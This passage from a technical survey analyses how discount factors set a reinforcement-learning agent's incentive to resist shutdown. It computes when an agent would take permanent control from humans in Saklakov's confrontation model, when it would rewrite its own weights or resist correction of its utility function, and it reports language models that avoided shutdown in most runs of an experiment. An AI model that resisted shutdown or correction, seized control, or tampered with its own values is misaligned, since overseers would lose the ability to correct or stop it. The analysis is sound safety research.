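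Conitzer also worries that the AI might delay its shutdown while it prepares, which depends partly on the discount factor. Suppose an agent receives −1 at every step, and an attempt to shut down now has a 10% chance of failing and leaving it running forever. With $\gamma=0.99$, running forever has a discounted value of −99, so the chance of failure reduces the agent's expected reward by 9.9. The agent would delay by up to ten steps for preparations that made success certain. With $\gamma=0.5$, running forever has a value of only −1, so the chance of failure reduces expected reward by 0.1. One step of delay reduces it by 0.5, so the agent makes its attempt immediately. Short-sightedness therefore looks like an advantage for a tripwire, since it gives the agent less reason to rearrange the world before shutting down.

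A shutdown goal can also lead an agent to avoid shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses rewards with the things that lead to them. If such an agent comes to find steps towards shutdown rewarding in themselves, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

### What the agent charges for a risk of death

Theorem 7 covers only actions that are certain to kill the agent. Many actions carry a smaller risk, which the agent can accept if the reward is large enough. In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, the risky action has a one-half chance of ending the run before its reward arrives. An agent with $\gamma=\tfrac12$ chose a safe reward of 1 over a risky reward of 2.

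To generalise, let the risky action pay $R$ and let $\gamma$ be anything below 1. In units of the present step's weight, always playing safe is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Always taking the risk is worth

$$R\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14\gamma+\tfrac18\gamma^2+\cdots\right)=\frac{R}{2-\gamma}$$

so the agent takes the risk only if

$$R>\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}=2+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

When the chance of death is one half, the reward $R$ must exceed $P+2$, where $P=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the value of survival. The 2 makes up for receiving the reward only half the time, and $P$ compensates for the one-half chance of losing the future. If the chance of death is $q$, the condition becomes $R>(1+qP)/(1-q)$.

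| $\gamma$ | Price of survival | Reward needed at a 50% risk | Reward needed at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 101 | 2.01 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1,001 | 11.1 |

Any far-sighted agent needs a large reward to accept an even chance of death, but a small reward is enough for a 1% risk unless $\gamma$ is very close to 1. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ will accept that risk at every step for a 20% increase in reward, which leaves it with less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 steps. The value it places on survival stays constant for as long as it lasts, and at every step it would still refuse a bonus of 8 to shut down for certain.

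### Discounting as a chance of survival

As the fixed-lifetime case showed, an agent that weighs all rewards equally but has a constant chance of ending at each step behaves like a geometric discounter. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) models the ending as a state that pays 0 forever, which the agent enters with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, whatever it does. One of the paper's examples is someone shutting down a robot. This state is the death state of Martin and colleagues, with the chance of entering it included in the discount factor.

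The mean number of further steps is then $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) uses a factor of 0.95, which gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods and also makes survival worth 19 periods.

If the discount factor is read as the probability of surviving each step, realistic values can be extremely close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process that a controller adjusts once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so $\gamma^{175{,}200}=0.7$ and $\gamma$ is about 0.999998. Survival is then worth roughly 491,000 hourly rewards, or 56 years of reward at the ordinary rate. The paper calls discounting a coarse model of a finite lifetime, which seems fair, since a constant risk of failure gives a fifty-year-old plant the same chance of lasting another year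 as a new one.

An agent may discount future rewards for reasons unrelated to shutdown and also face a risk that people will shut it down. If they do so with probability $p$ at each step, the reward $j$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^j$ and arrives with probability $(1-p)^j$, so the agent plans as if its discount factor were $\gamma(1-p)$. With $p=0.01$, a factor of 0.99 becomes 0.9801, and the reward the agent would require to accept shutdown now drops from 99 to 49.25. A factor of 0.9 becomes 0.891, and the required reward drops from 9 to 8.17. An agent that expects people to shut it down soon therefore requires less reward to accept shutdown now.

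That drop in price is also what the agent stands to gain by getting rid of the risk:

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma(1-p)}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

At $p=0.01$ this is 49.75 rewards for $\gamma=0.99$ but only 0.83 for $\gamma=0.9$. The more patient agent values its future eleven times as much and values protecting it sixty times as much, because it cares more about each later step and also looks across more steps at which the 1% risk could strike.

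### When the agent can remove the risk

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, builds a model around this incentive. An AI earns $r$ per step, and at each step people shut it down with probability $p$. At any time it can "confront" them instead, which means taking permanent control at a one-time cost $C$ and never facing shutdown again. Because nothing in the situation changes with time, the agent should either confront at once or not at all. With $r=1$, confronting is the better choice when

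$$C<\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.01$, the limit is 48.75. This is one less than the 49.75 above because the confronting agent loses one step's reward during the takeover. A less patient agent, with $\gamma=0.9$ and the same $p$, has a limit of −0.17. It would give up 1 to gain 0.83, so it would not confront even if it lost nothing else. If the risk rises to 10% per step, the same agent's limit rises to 3.74.

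A free takeover is worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds $((1-\gamma)/\gamma)^2$, the inverse square of the most reward the agent would give up to survive. This threshold is 1 in 81 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 1 in 9,801 for $\gamma=0.99$. An agent with $\gamma$ below one half never confronts, even if it is certain to face shutdown at the next step, because it values its whole future less than the reward it would have to skip.

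These results fit poorly with Saklakov's opening proposition that a misaligned agent has a positive incentive to take control under almost any reward function. In the model, either a high cost or a low discount factor cancels the incentive. Saklakov's list of cases includes several where the agent does better by cooperating.

The figure of 48.75 also generously assumes that takeover always succeeds and that the agent earns as much reward afterward as before. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the agent with $\gamma=0.99$ would need at least a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if it gave up no reward to make the attempt. If the agent needed people's help to earn reward, and its reward without them fell below about 51% of the old level, takeover would leave it worse off even if success were certain and the attempt itself required no loss of reward.

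The assumption of a fixed $p$ is harder to defend. People are more likely to shut down a system that alarms them, so an agent could lower its risk of shutdown by behaving well. Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible if the agent loses nothing by confronting, since people who foresee an attack will shut the agent down first. But his calculation keeps $p$ the same even when people decide to trust the agent. If trust brought the risk below 1 in 9,801 per step, the agent with $\gamma=0.99$ would do better to cooperate, and both sides could leave things as they were.

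### From valuing survival to resisting shutdown

In Saklakov's model, an agent that values its future enough will fight for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this kind of inference because an agent does not necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

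*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, applies the argument to shutdown. An agent may have many goals, and survival can serve one of them while conflicting with the rest. An agent that cares what people want may also change its preferences when asked to stop, much as Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The request is also evidence that people expect something bad to happen if the agent continues, and this alone might make stopping look better. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that even a real preference for continuing produces no resistance unless the system has an action that can affect the shutdown and a policy that uses it.

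AIμ is defined to maximize its discounted reward, so it takes an available action that prevents shutdown if that action saves more discounted reward than it gives up. Concern for people's wishes can restrain it only through its rewards, and only if the effect on them is large enough. In Saklakov's model with $p=0.01$, a penalty for confronting people has to exceed 48.75 ordinary rewards to deter an agent with $\gamma=0.99$, and 908 to deter one with $\gamma=0.999$. A penalty that deters one agent may therefore be far too small to deter a more patient one with the same ordinary rewards.

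The evidence in a shutdown request can't make AIμ stop, because AIμ already knows its environment. It could influence AIξ, which is still learning, but how much depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If no reward is negative, continuing can never look worse than death, however alarming the request. The agent may come to expect less from its future and so accept a smaller bonus for shutting down, but it will still require some bonus. If disasters can receive negative rewards, the request can make shutting down the better choice. Suppose a catastrophe at the next step would count as −1,000. An agent with $\gamma=0.99$ and a future otherwise worth 99 would then choose to shut down once the request raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

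Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the inference more generally. He asks what agents that maximise expected utility would do if their final goals were drawn at random. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals contains "at least an element of truth", and he counts staying alive as a form of power. But the claim may have little predictive value for particular choices, because one often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney is also sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

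Thorstad's objection still has force on that last doubt. AIμ resists shutdown under the stated conditions because its definition requires it to maximise reward, and nobody has shown that a trained system works this way. Even observed resistance may have another cause. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. Three of the models avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to let the shutdown go ahead, and the resistance disappeared. Those models had probably been trying to finish a task, not to protect future reward. To detect resistance motivated by future reward, an experimenter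 would have to vary how much reward lay ahead and check whether the resistance rose and fell with it.

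## Agents that change their plans: fixed look-ahead and hyperbolic discounting

An agent with geometric discount weights that would refuse a bonus for shutting down next week will still refuse it when next week comes. An agent whose weights depend on delay but are not geometric can plan to accept the shutdown and then refuse it, or the reverse, because how much reward it would give up to keep running depends on how far away the choice is.

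### When an agent keeps to its plans

Lattimore and Hutter studied agents that may use different weights at every step. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent, at step $k$, gives to the reward at step $t$. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, a plan that is best by the weights of one step is still best by the weights of every later step. Their Theorem 13 identifies the weights with this property. For each step $k$ there must be a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

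$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

The agent may scale all its weights up or down as it ages, but the ratio between the weights of any two future steps must stay the same.

Such weights are sufficient for consistency, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking of plans. They are also necessary, because whenever the ratio between two weights changes, some pair of rewards makes the agent reverse its plan. For example, suppose that at step 1 the agent gives a reward at step 50 twice the weight of a reward at step 60, but at step 40 gives the earlier reward three times the weight. At step 50 it can either take a reward of 0.4 or wait for a reward of 1 at step 60. At step 1 it plans to wait, because the 0.4 is worth only as much as 0.8 at step 60. At step 40 it plans to take the 0.4, which is now worth as much as 1.2 at step 60.

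A fixed lifetime meets the condition for time consistency because the agent uses the same list of discount weights throughout. Theorists often assume time consistency. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results beyond geometric weights only to time-consistent weights that fall faster than some geometric sequence.

Now suppose that weights depend only on delay, and let $w_n$ be the weight of a reward $n$ steps away. A reward at step $t$ has weight $w_{t-1}$ as seen from step 1 and $w_{t-2}$ as seen from step 2. Theorem 13 then requires a constant $\alpha$ such that

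$$w_{t-2}=\alpha\,w_{t-1}\qquad\text{for all } t\ge 2$$

This gives $w_1=w_0/\alpha$, $w_2=w_0/\alpha^2$, and in general $w_n=w_0\gamma^n$ with $\gamma=1/\alpha$, so only geometric weights qualify. Strotz (1955) had proved the same result in continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, for a person deciding how to spread consumption over the years. He explained that under geometric weights, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same whether the person judges it in 1956 or in 1957, so the person has no reason to revise the plan.

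Strotz also distinguished weighting a day by its calendar date from weighting it by how far away it is. Someone may give extra weight to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. Weight based on how near the day is changes as time passes, so only this kind of discounting can make them change their plan.

### Always one step from collecting

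An agent with fixed look-ahead $H$ gives weight 1 to the present reward and the next $H-1$ rewards, and weight 0 to all later rewards. At the next step, this window moves forward by one. Hutter's original definition of AIXI leaves the horizon unspecified, and fixed look-ahead is one way to set it. Many game-playing programs also search a fixed number of moves ahead.

These weights fail the condition in Theorem 13. With $H=10$, the agent at step 1 gives weight 1 to step 10 and 0 to step 11. At step 2 it gives both steps weight 1.

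Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the damage with an agent whose look-ahead is only 2. The agent can collect a reward once, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on, and it gets 0 at every other step. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to collect at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and because the same thing happens at every later step, it never collects the reward.

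An agent with no end date also waits forever for a growing reward, but at every step it plans to keep waiting. The look-ahead agent always has a sensible plan to collect very soon, but never carries it out. A longer look-ahead doesn't help. With $H=1000$, the agent always plans to collect 999 steps later, when the reward is the best in its window. A geometric agent carries out its plan to collect.

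In this example, the state after collecting gives a reward of 0 forever, so it is formally the death state. The agent gets no reward for continuing, and at every step it prefers ending its run at the next step to continuing without collecting. But because it refuses at every step to enter the death state, an observer might mistakenly conclude that it values survival very highly.

By this reference's own calculation, the same thing happens with the standing offer of shutdown. An agent with look-ahead 10 plans to earn $r$ at each of nine steps and take the bonus $b$ at the tenth, for a total of $9r+b$. This beats taking $b$ now, however large $b$ is. At the next step the window has moved, and the best plan is again to take the bonus nine steps later. The agent therefore never accepts, even for a bonus worth a million ordinary rewards, though it would accept a bonus worth 10 if the offer came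 only once.

Lattimore and Hutter thought serious trouble of this kind was rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like those in the example. But an agent that can work for any length of time before accepting shutdown does have such rewards.

### One offer seen from two distances

Suppose an agent considers the one-time offer in the test choice $j$ steps before it arrives. Whatever it earns in the meantime is the same either way, so the price of survival is the weight of everything after the offer divided by the weight of the offer's own step:

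$$P_j=\frac{w_{j+1}+w_{j+2}+w_{j+3}+\cdots}{w_j}$$

The results that follow are this reference's own calculations. An agent with look-ahead 10 counts nine further rewards at the moment of choice, so $P_0=9$. Six steps earlier, its window covers the six steps before the offer, the offer itself and only three steps after it:

$$P_6=\frac{1+1+1}{1}=3$$

If the bonus is worth 5 ordinary rewards, the agent therefore plans, six steps ahead, to take it and shut down. When the time comes, the agent refuses the same offer because it now counts six more steps of rewards that it would lose by shutting down.

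Hyperbolic discounting produces the opposite reversal. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, illustrate it with sums of money weighted by $1/(1+\text{delay})$, where delay is in days. On Monday, an agent values 16 on Tuesday at 8 and 30 on Wednesday at 10, so it plans to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday, it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at only 15, so it takes the 16.

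These weights have an infinite sum, so in the test choice the agent would refuse any finite bonus at any distance. The weights $1/(1+\text{delay})^2$ have the same general shape and a finite sum. At the moment of choice they give

$$P_0=\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\approx0.645$$

and ten steps ahead they give

$$P_{10}=\frac{\frac{1}{12^2}+\frac{1}{13^2}+\frac{1}{14^2}+\cdots}{\frac{1}{11^2}}\approx\frac{0.0869}{0.00826}\approx10.5$$

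Ten steps before the offer, this agent plans to refuse the bonus of 5 and keep running. When the offer arrives, it accepts, and it would have accepted a bonus smaller than one ordinary reward. The table also includes an agent with geometric discounting for comparison.

| Steps until the offer | Price, look-ahead 10 | Price, $1/(1+\text{delay})^2$ | Price, geometric with $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
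| 10 | offer not counted | 10.5 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 | 9 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.645 | 9 |

The two reversals differ because the agents treat an extra step of delay differently. For the hyperbolic agent, an extra step matters a great deal when it is close and very little when it is far away. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with the weights $1/(1+\text{delay})$, the first step of delay halves the weight of a reward, but the tenth multiplies it by 10/11. From a distance, the bonus and the life after it therefore look almost equally remote, and the life is much longer. Up close, only the bonus is immediate. The look-ahead agent gives equal weight to all rewards within its window and ignores any beyond it. As the offer approaches, the window extends further past it.

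Asking such an agent in advance whether it will accept shutdown can therefore mislead in either direction. The look-ahead agent agrees and later refuses, while the hyperbolic agent refuses and later agrees. Both answer truthfully, since each reports what its weights favour at the time.

A hyperbolic curve doesn't always cause a reversal. As the fixed-lifetime case showed, an agent that faces a constant but unknown risk of ending can arrive at such a curve by averaging over the possible risks. Suppose its chance of surviving to step $t$ is $S(t)=1/(1+\kappa t)$. If it is still running at step $s$, its chance of reaching step $t$ becomes $S(t)/S(s)$ by Bayes' rule. This is the original curve multiplied by a constant, so the condition in Theorem 13 holds and the agent keeps to its plans. Reversals appear only if the agent restarts the curve at every step instead of updating its risk estimate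 on having survived.

### Foreseeing the change

An inconsistent agent's behaviour depends on whether it knows that it will change its mind. Strotz used the word "spendthrift" for a person who doesn't know this. Each day, a spendthrift makes the best plan by that day's weights, and never learns from the differences between plans. The agents described so far all behave this way. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides et al., 2017) reports a simulated hyperbolic agent that postponed the same plan at every step.

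A person who knows that their preferences will change can either restrict their later choices or choose a plan that they will follow. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls an agent that takes the second approach sophisticated. Such an agent looks for a strategy that none of its future selves would want to abandon.

Lattimore and Hutter model the sophisticated agent as a game with one player for each step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and values the resulting rewards by its own weights. In their example, the step-1 player gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the first three rewards, and the step-2 player gives weights of 3 and 1 to the second and third. The agent can take a reward of 4 at once and then nothing, which is worth 8 to the step-1 player. Or it can move on, and the step-2 player then chooses between two sequences:

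| Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Worth to the step-1 player | Worth to the step-2 player |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that doesn't foresee the conflict moves on, hoping for 9, and ends up with 5, while one that foresees it takes the 8 because it knows that moving on leads to 5.

A plan is sub-game perfect if, after every possible history, no player can do better by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove (Theorem 18) that at least one such plan exists for any weights, provided that there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the value of very distant rewards shrinks to zero. They cut off all rewards after some step, find a plan for the resulting finite game by working backwards, and then move the cut-off later and later. To handle the steps after the cut-off, they give the agent an extra action called "death",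 which leads to zero reward forever.

There may be several such plans, however. Example 19 returns to the agent with look-ahead 2 and the growing reward. If the step-1 player expects the step-2 player to collect, it waits, because waiting gives it 2/3 instead of 1/2. If it expects the step-2 player to wait, it collects the 1/2 itself, because any later reward falls outside its window. The agent can therefore plan to collect at every odd step, which gives the step-1 player 1/2, or at every even step, which gives it 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the step-1 player could choose the better plan because it moves first, but they regard the ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

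Foresight also changes how an agent responds to a standing offer of shutdown. An agent with look-ahead 10 that doesn't foresee its changes of mind never accepts such an offer. Suppose instead that it does foresee them and that the bonus is worth 20 ordinary rewards. If it expects a later self to accept within the next nine steps, it does better to work until then. If it doesn't, refusing gives it only the ten ordinary rewards in its window, so it accepts. In every sub-game perfect plan, the agent accepts at exactly one of any ten consecutive steps, so it shuts down within its first ten steps. There are ten such plans, one for each step at which it could first accept. If the bonus is worth less than 10 ordinary rewards, the only sub-game perfect plan is never to accept.

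### Paying to bind a later self

An agent that foresees its change of mind may prefer to prevent it. Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013) gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who knows they become short-sighted in the evenings and pours the alcohol away in the morning. Strotz noted that people restrict their own future choices in this way even when they have to give something up to do so, and he opened his paper with Odysseus asking to be bound.

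Suppose the bonus is again worth 5 ordinary rewards. Six steps before the test choice, the look-ahead agent values accepting at 5 and refusing at 3, but it knows it will refuse. It would therefore give up as much as 2 ordinary rewards in advance to ensure that it shuts down when the time comes, for example by handing control of the switch to somebody else.

The hyperbolic agent prefers the reverse. Ten steps before the offer, it values its life after the offer at 10.5 and the bonus at only 5, but it correctly predicts that it will take the bonus. It would therefore give up some reward now to have the offer withdrawn. A reward ten steps away has a weight of only 1/121, so the difference of 5.5 is worth about 0.046 of an ordinary reward now. For this bonus, the agent wouldn't give up more at any other distance, because further away the difference is discounted more heavily, and closer to the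 offer the bonus is worth more relative to the life after it.

An agent can therefore value its survival at more than ten ordinary rewards and yet refuse to give up a twentieth of one in advance to secure it. This is because the value of survival is measured against rewards around the time of the offer, while committing in advance means giving up a reward that the agent could have today for the sake of those later ones. An experimenter who measured self-preservation by what the agent gives up in advance would badly underestimate how much it values survival.

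Miller and Yampolskiy describe stranger ways for an agent to bind itself. It could reduce its later self's intelligence or corrupt the later self's information. The later self, aware that its earlier self could judge better, might then decide to follow the old plan. This works only if the earlier self can foresee the situations the later self will face, and Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the weakened self might make poor decisions.

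### Rewriting the weights

An agent that can edit its own program could change its discount weights instead of restricting its later choices. Miller and Yampolskiy propose that an agent with weights $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the delay, would replace them with $1/(1+t+m)$, where $m$ is the time since the change. Delay is then measured from the date of the rewrite rather than from the present. Every later self uses the same list of weights, so the agent is time-consistent by Theorem 13. In the short post *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) had already observed that such an agent's discounting would flatten over the rest of its life.

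Fixing the weights in this way has a large effect on self-preservation. For the agent with weights $1/(1+\text{delay})^2$, the smallest immediate bonus for which it would accept shutdown is still 0.645 at the moment of the rewrite, but it rises to 10.5 ten steps later and about 100.5 after a hundred steps. The rewrite therefore turns an agent that would accept shutdown for almost any immediate bonus into one that requires a steadily larger bonus as it ages. An agent with look-ahead 10 that fixes its window cares about survival for only ten steps and is then indifferent to shutdown.

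A designer can also fix the discount weights from the start. Moghimi and colleagues trained agents with hyperbolic weights counted from the beginning of each episode, so the best action in a given situation can depend on the time. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues ignored elapsed time. The newer method reached high returns faster and also did better on Atari games.

Whether an agent would rewrite its own weights depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can replace their own utility function (the rule that scores outcomes). Its example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board.

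A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then, so it uses the bug. An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function but assumes that its later actions will follow its present policy whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to using the bug and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but it foresees how a change would affect its later actions. It doesn't use the bug because its altered self would have no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent adopts only policies that remain optimal under its original utility function.

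That proof assumes a single geometric discount factor. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) makes the same assumption in its earlier proof that an agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting. Hibbard's proof starts with a supposed improvement, shows that it would also have to be an improvement when judged at the next step, and derives a contradiction. If the discount weights shift as the agent ages, the change is judged differently at the next step and the argument fails.

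A realistic agent with such weights has a reason to rewrite its later selves. It wants its later actions to serve its present preferences, but because its weights are inconsistent, its later selves will act against those preferences if it leaves itself alone. A realistic agent with consistent weights doesn't have this problem, so the same reasoning leads it to leave itself alone. The ignorant agent has no reason to rewrite its later selves even if its weights are inconsistent, because it assumes they will follow today's plan anyway.

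*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws the same distinction for agents whose reward function may change. In its example, a faulty function rewards an agent for gathering rocks instead of diamonds, and a user will correct the function if the agent passes by. An agent that takes its future change of preferences into account avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the change neither avoids nor seeks the correction. It ends up being corrected and gathers diamonds. The paper suggests that training with some variants of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, may lead agents to take the change into account, while training with Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may lead them to ignore it.

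An agent with a reason to rewrite its weights may still not do it. Miller and Yampolskiy note that it may lack access to its own program, dislike being modified, have easier ways to bind itself, or want to hide the ability from people. It may also lose more from the time a rewrite takes than it gains from the change. The hyperbolic agent's figure of 0.046 shows that the gain can be very small. Miller and Yampolskiy are less convincing when they argue that an AI whose preferences emerge unpredictably will almost certainly be inconsistent because most discount functions are. We can't tell from the number of possible functions which ones training tends to produce, and designers mostly use geometric weights.

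The result also depends on the discount factor staying the same. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents whose geometric discount factor changes over time, and again models each agent as a game among its successive selves. Suppose that operators plan to lower an agent's factor from 0.99 to 0.9, which reduces the value it places on survival from 99 to 9, and then offer it a bonus of 50 to shut down. After the change, the agent will accept. Before the change, a realistic agent foresees that its later self will accept 50 for a future it now values at 99, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

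### Keeping preferences and staying switched on

An agent that protects its present preferences doesn't necessarily keep itself running. Six steps before the bonus of 5, the look-ahead agent's present weights favour shutting down, while its later self's weights favour continuing. If the agent preserves its present weights, or binds its later self to act on them, it arranges its own shutdown. The hyperbolic agent ten steps ahead has the same reason to control its later self, but preserving its preferences means staying on.

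An agent can also keep running without keeping its preferences. The hedonistic agent gives up its original goal when it sets its utility to the maximum. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its new scores, and could be hard to stop. In milder cases, they add, it would not care whether it was shut down. The outcome plausibly depends on the utility that the new function assigns to being off. If that utility is 0, shutdown would deprive the agent of the maximum reward at every future step, but if it is also the maximum, the agent would lose nothing.

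The realistic agent has a different fault. It will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function if they gave it the wrong one. This doesn't imply that it will resist being switched off. An agent with a fixed lifetime could keep its preferences unchanged and still have no incentive to resist shutdown after the last time step that counts toward its utility.

### Nearly consistent weights

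A real machine rounds its numbers and cannot search infinitely far ahead, so even an agent designed to discount geometrically will be slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 15 limits the harm. It compares the best plan by the step-1 weights with what the agent gets, by the same weights, if it plans afresh at every step. The difference, called the regret, satisfies

$$V^*_{d^1}-V^{\text{replanning}}_{d^1}\le\varepsilon+D_{1,t}+\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}D_{k,k+1},\qquad D_{k,j}=\sum_{i\ge\max(k,j)}\bigl|d^k_i-d^j_i\bigr|$$

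Here the values are plain weighted sums of rewards between 0 and 1. $D_{k,j}$ adds up the differences between the weights used at steps $k$ and $j$, and $t$ is the first step after which the original plan's expected gain is at most $\varepsilon$. Small differences in the weights give a small regret, but the differences accumulate. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case in which the regret almost reaches the bound, so the bound can't be much tighter in general.

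In another example calculated for this reference, a geometric agent looks only $H$ steps ahead. Applying the theorem with $\varepsilon=0$ shows that its regret is at most $2\gamma^H$ times the largest value it could possibly get. With $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is about 15% of that value for a look-ahead of 50 steps and about 1.2% for 100 steps. For an agent that weights the next 10 steps equally, the same calculation gives a bound of 20. This bound is uninformative because the agent could get at most 10, and the earlier example of the agent that never collected its reward shows that no informative bound holds in general for such agents.

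The range of bonuses that cause reversals over survival shrinks in the same way. With $\gamma=0.95$ and a look-ahead of 100 steps, the bonus needed to outweigh survival is 18.88 at the moment of choice and 18.80 when the choice is ten steps away. The agent still reverses its decision for a bonus between these values, such as 18.85, but for any bonus outside that range it decides the same way at both distances.

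## An agent whose horizon grows with age

An agent can become more far-sighted as it ages without changing its plans, as long as the weight of each reward depends on the step at which it arrives, not on how far away that step is. Under power discounting, for example, the weight falls as a power of the step number. Neighbouring steps late in the agent's life have almost equal weights, so an old agent cares about a longer stretch of the future than a young one.

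### A price equal to the agent's age

The simplest case is quadratic discounting, with weights

$$\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$$

When we add these up from step $t$ onward, everything cancels except the first term, so $\Gamma_t=1/t$. The price of survival is then

$$\frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t}=\frac{1}{t+1}\cdot t(t+1)=t$$

At step 10, the agent accepts shutdown for any bonus worth more than 10 ordinary rewards, and at step 1,000 it requires a bonus worth more than 1,000. With a fixed lifetime, the required bonus shrinks as the agent ages, and with geometric discounting it stays constant.

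If rewards can't exceed 1, the agent eventually reaches an age at which no bonus is large enough for it to accept. For an agent that earns 0.01 per step, the largest possible bonus is worth 100 ordinary rewards, so it refuses every offer after step 100. A geometric agent with $\gamma=0.95$ and the same income would accept a bonus of 0.2 at any age.

The agent's preferences stay consistent even though the bonus it requires to give up survival grows with age. Suppose at step 10 the agent considers an offer due at step 100. The bonus has a weight of $1/(100\cdot101)$ and all the later steps together have a weight of $1/101$, so the required bonus is 100 whether the agent calculates it at step 10 or at step 100. An agent that would accept an immediate bonus of 50 at step 10 already plans to refuse the same bonus at step 100, and it has no reason to bind its later self.

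Suppose that once an offer opens, the agent can at every step either earn $r$ or take a bonus of $20r$ and shut down. The agent takes the bonus immediately if the offer opens before step 19, but never takes it if the offer opens after step 19.

Some growing horizons lack this consistency. Hutter warned that an agent can perform very badly if it counts all rewards equally up to a moving cut-off, such as step $k^2$ when it is at step $k$. In his example, the agent can collect a reward only once, and collecting it at step $k$ gives $(k-1)/k$. At step 10 the agent plans to collect at step 100, at step 11 it plans to collect at step 121, and it never collects. An agent with quadratic weights collects at step 2 and gets 0.5. If the opportunity first arises at step 100, it collects immediately and gets 0.99.

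Raising a geometric agent's discount factor over time also makes it inconsistent. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) presents a learning algorithm that does this, with a planning horizon that grows roughly as the fifth root of its running time. Each increase makes the agent value survival more, so it can plan to accept a bonus and later refuse it. The algorithm also effectively discards its earlier experience whenever the horizon changes.

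### Survival as evidence of durability

Like geometric and hyperbolic weights, quadratic weights can come from beliefs about risk. Suppose that an agent counts all rewards equally and has a constant but unknown chance $p$ of surviving each step. If its initial beliefs about $p$ have density $2(1-p)$, its chance of reaching step $t$ is

$$\int_0^1 2(1-p)\,p^{\,t-1}\,dp=\frac{2}{t(t+1)}$$

This is twice the quadratic weight, and doubling every weight doesn't change any decision. The agent initially expects a short life, but each step it survives is evidence that $p$ is high. By step $t$ it expects to run for another $t$ steps, so it values survival as much as $t$ ordinary rewards.

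### Waiting to remove a threat

In Saklakov's model, a geometric agent that can take control and end the risk of shutdown does so at once or never, while an agent with quadratic weights may plan to do so later. Suppose the quadratic agent faces a 1% chance of shutdown after every step and can permanently remove this risk at any time by giving up 50 ordinary rewards once.

Before step 50 the agent's whole future is worth less than 50, so paying would be a loss. Even after protection becomes worth its cost, the agent does better to delay for a while, because the cost has less weight the later it falls. Paying at step $t$ is better than paying one step later when

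$$0.01\,t>50\cdot\frac{0.01\,t+2}{t+2}$$

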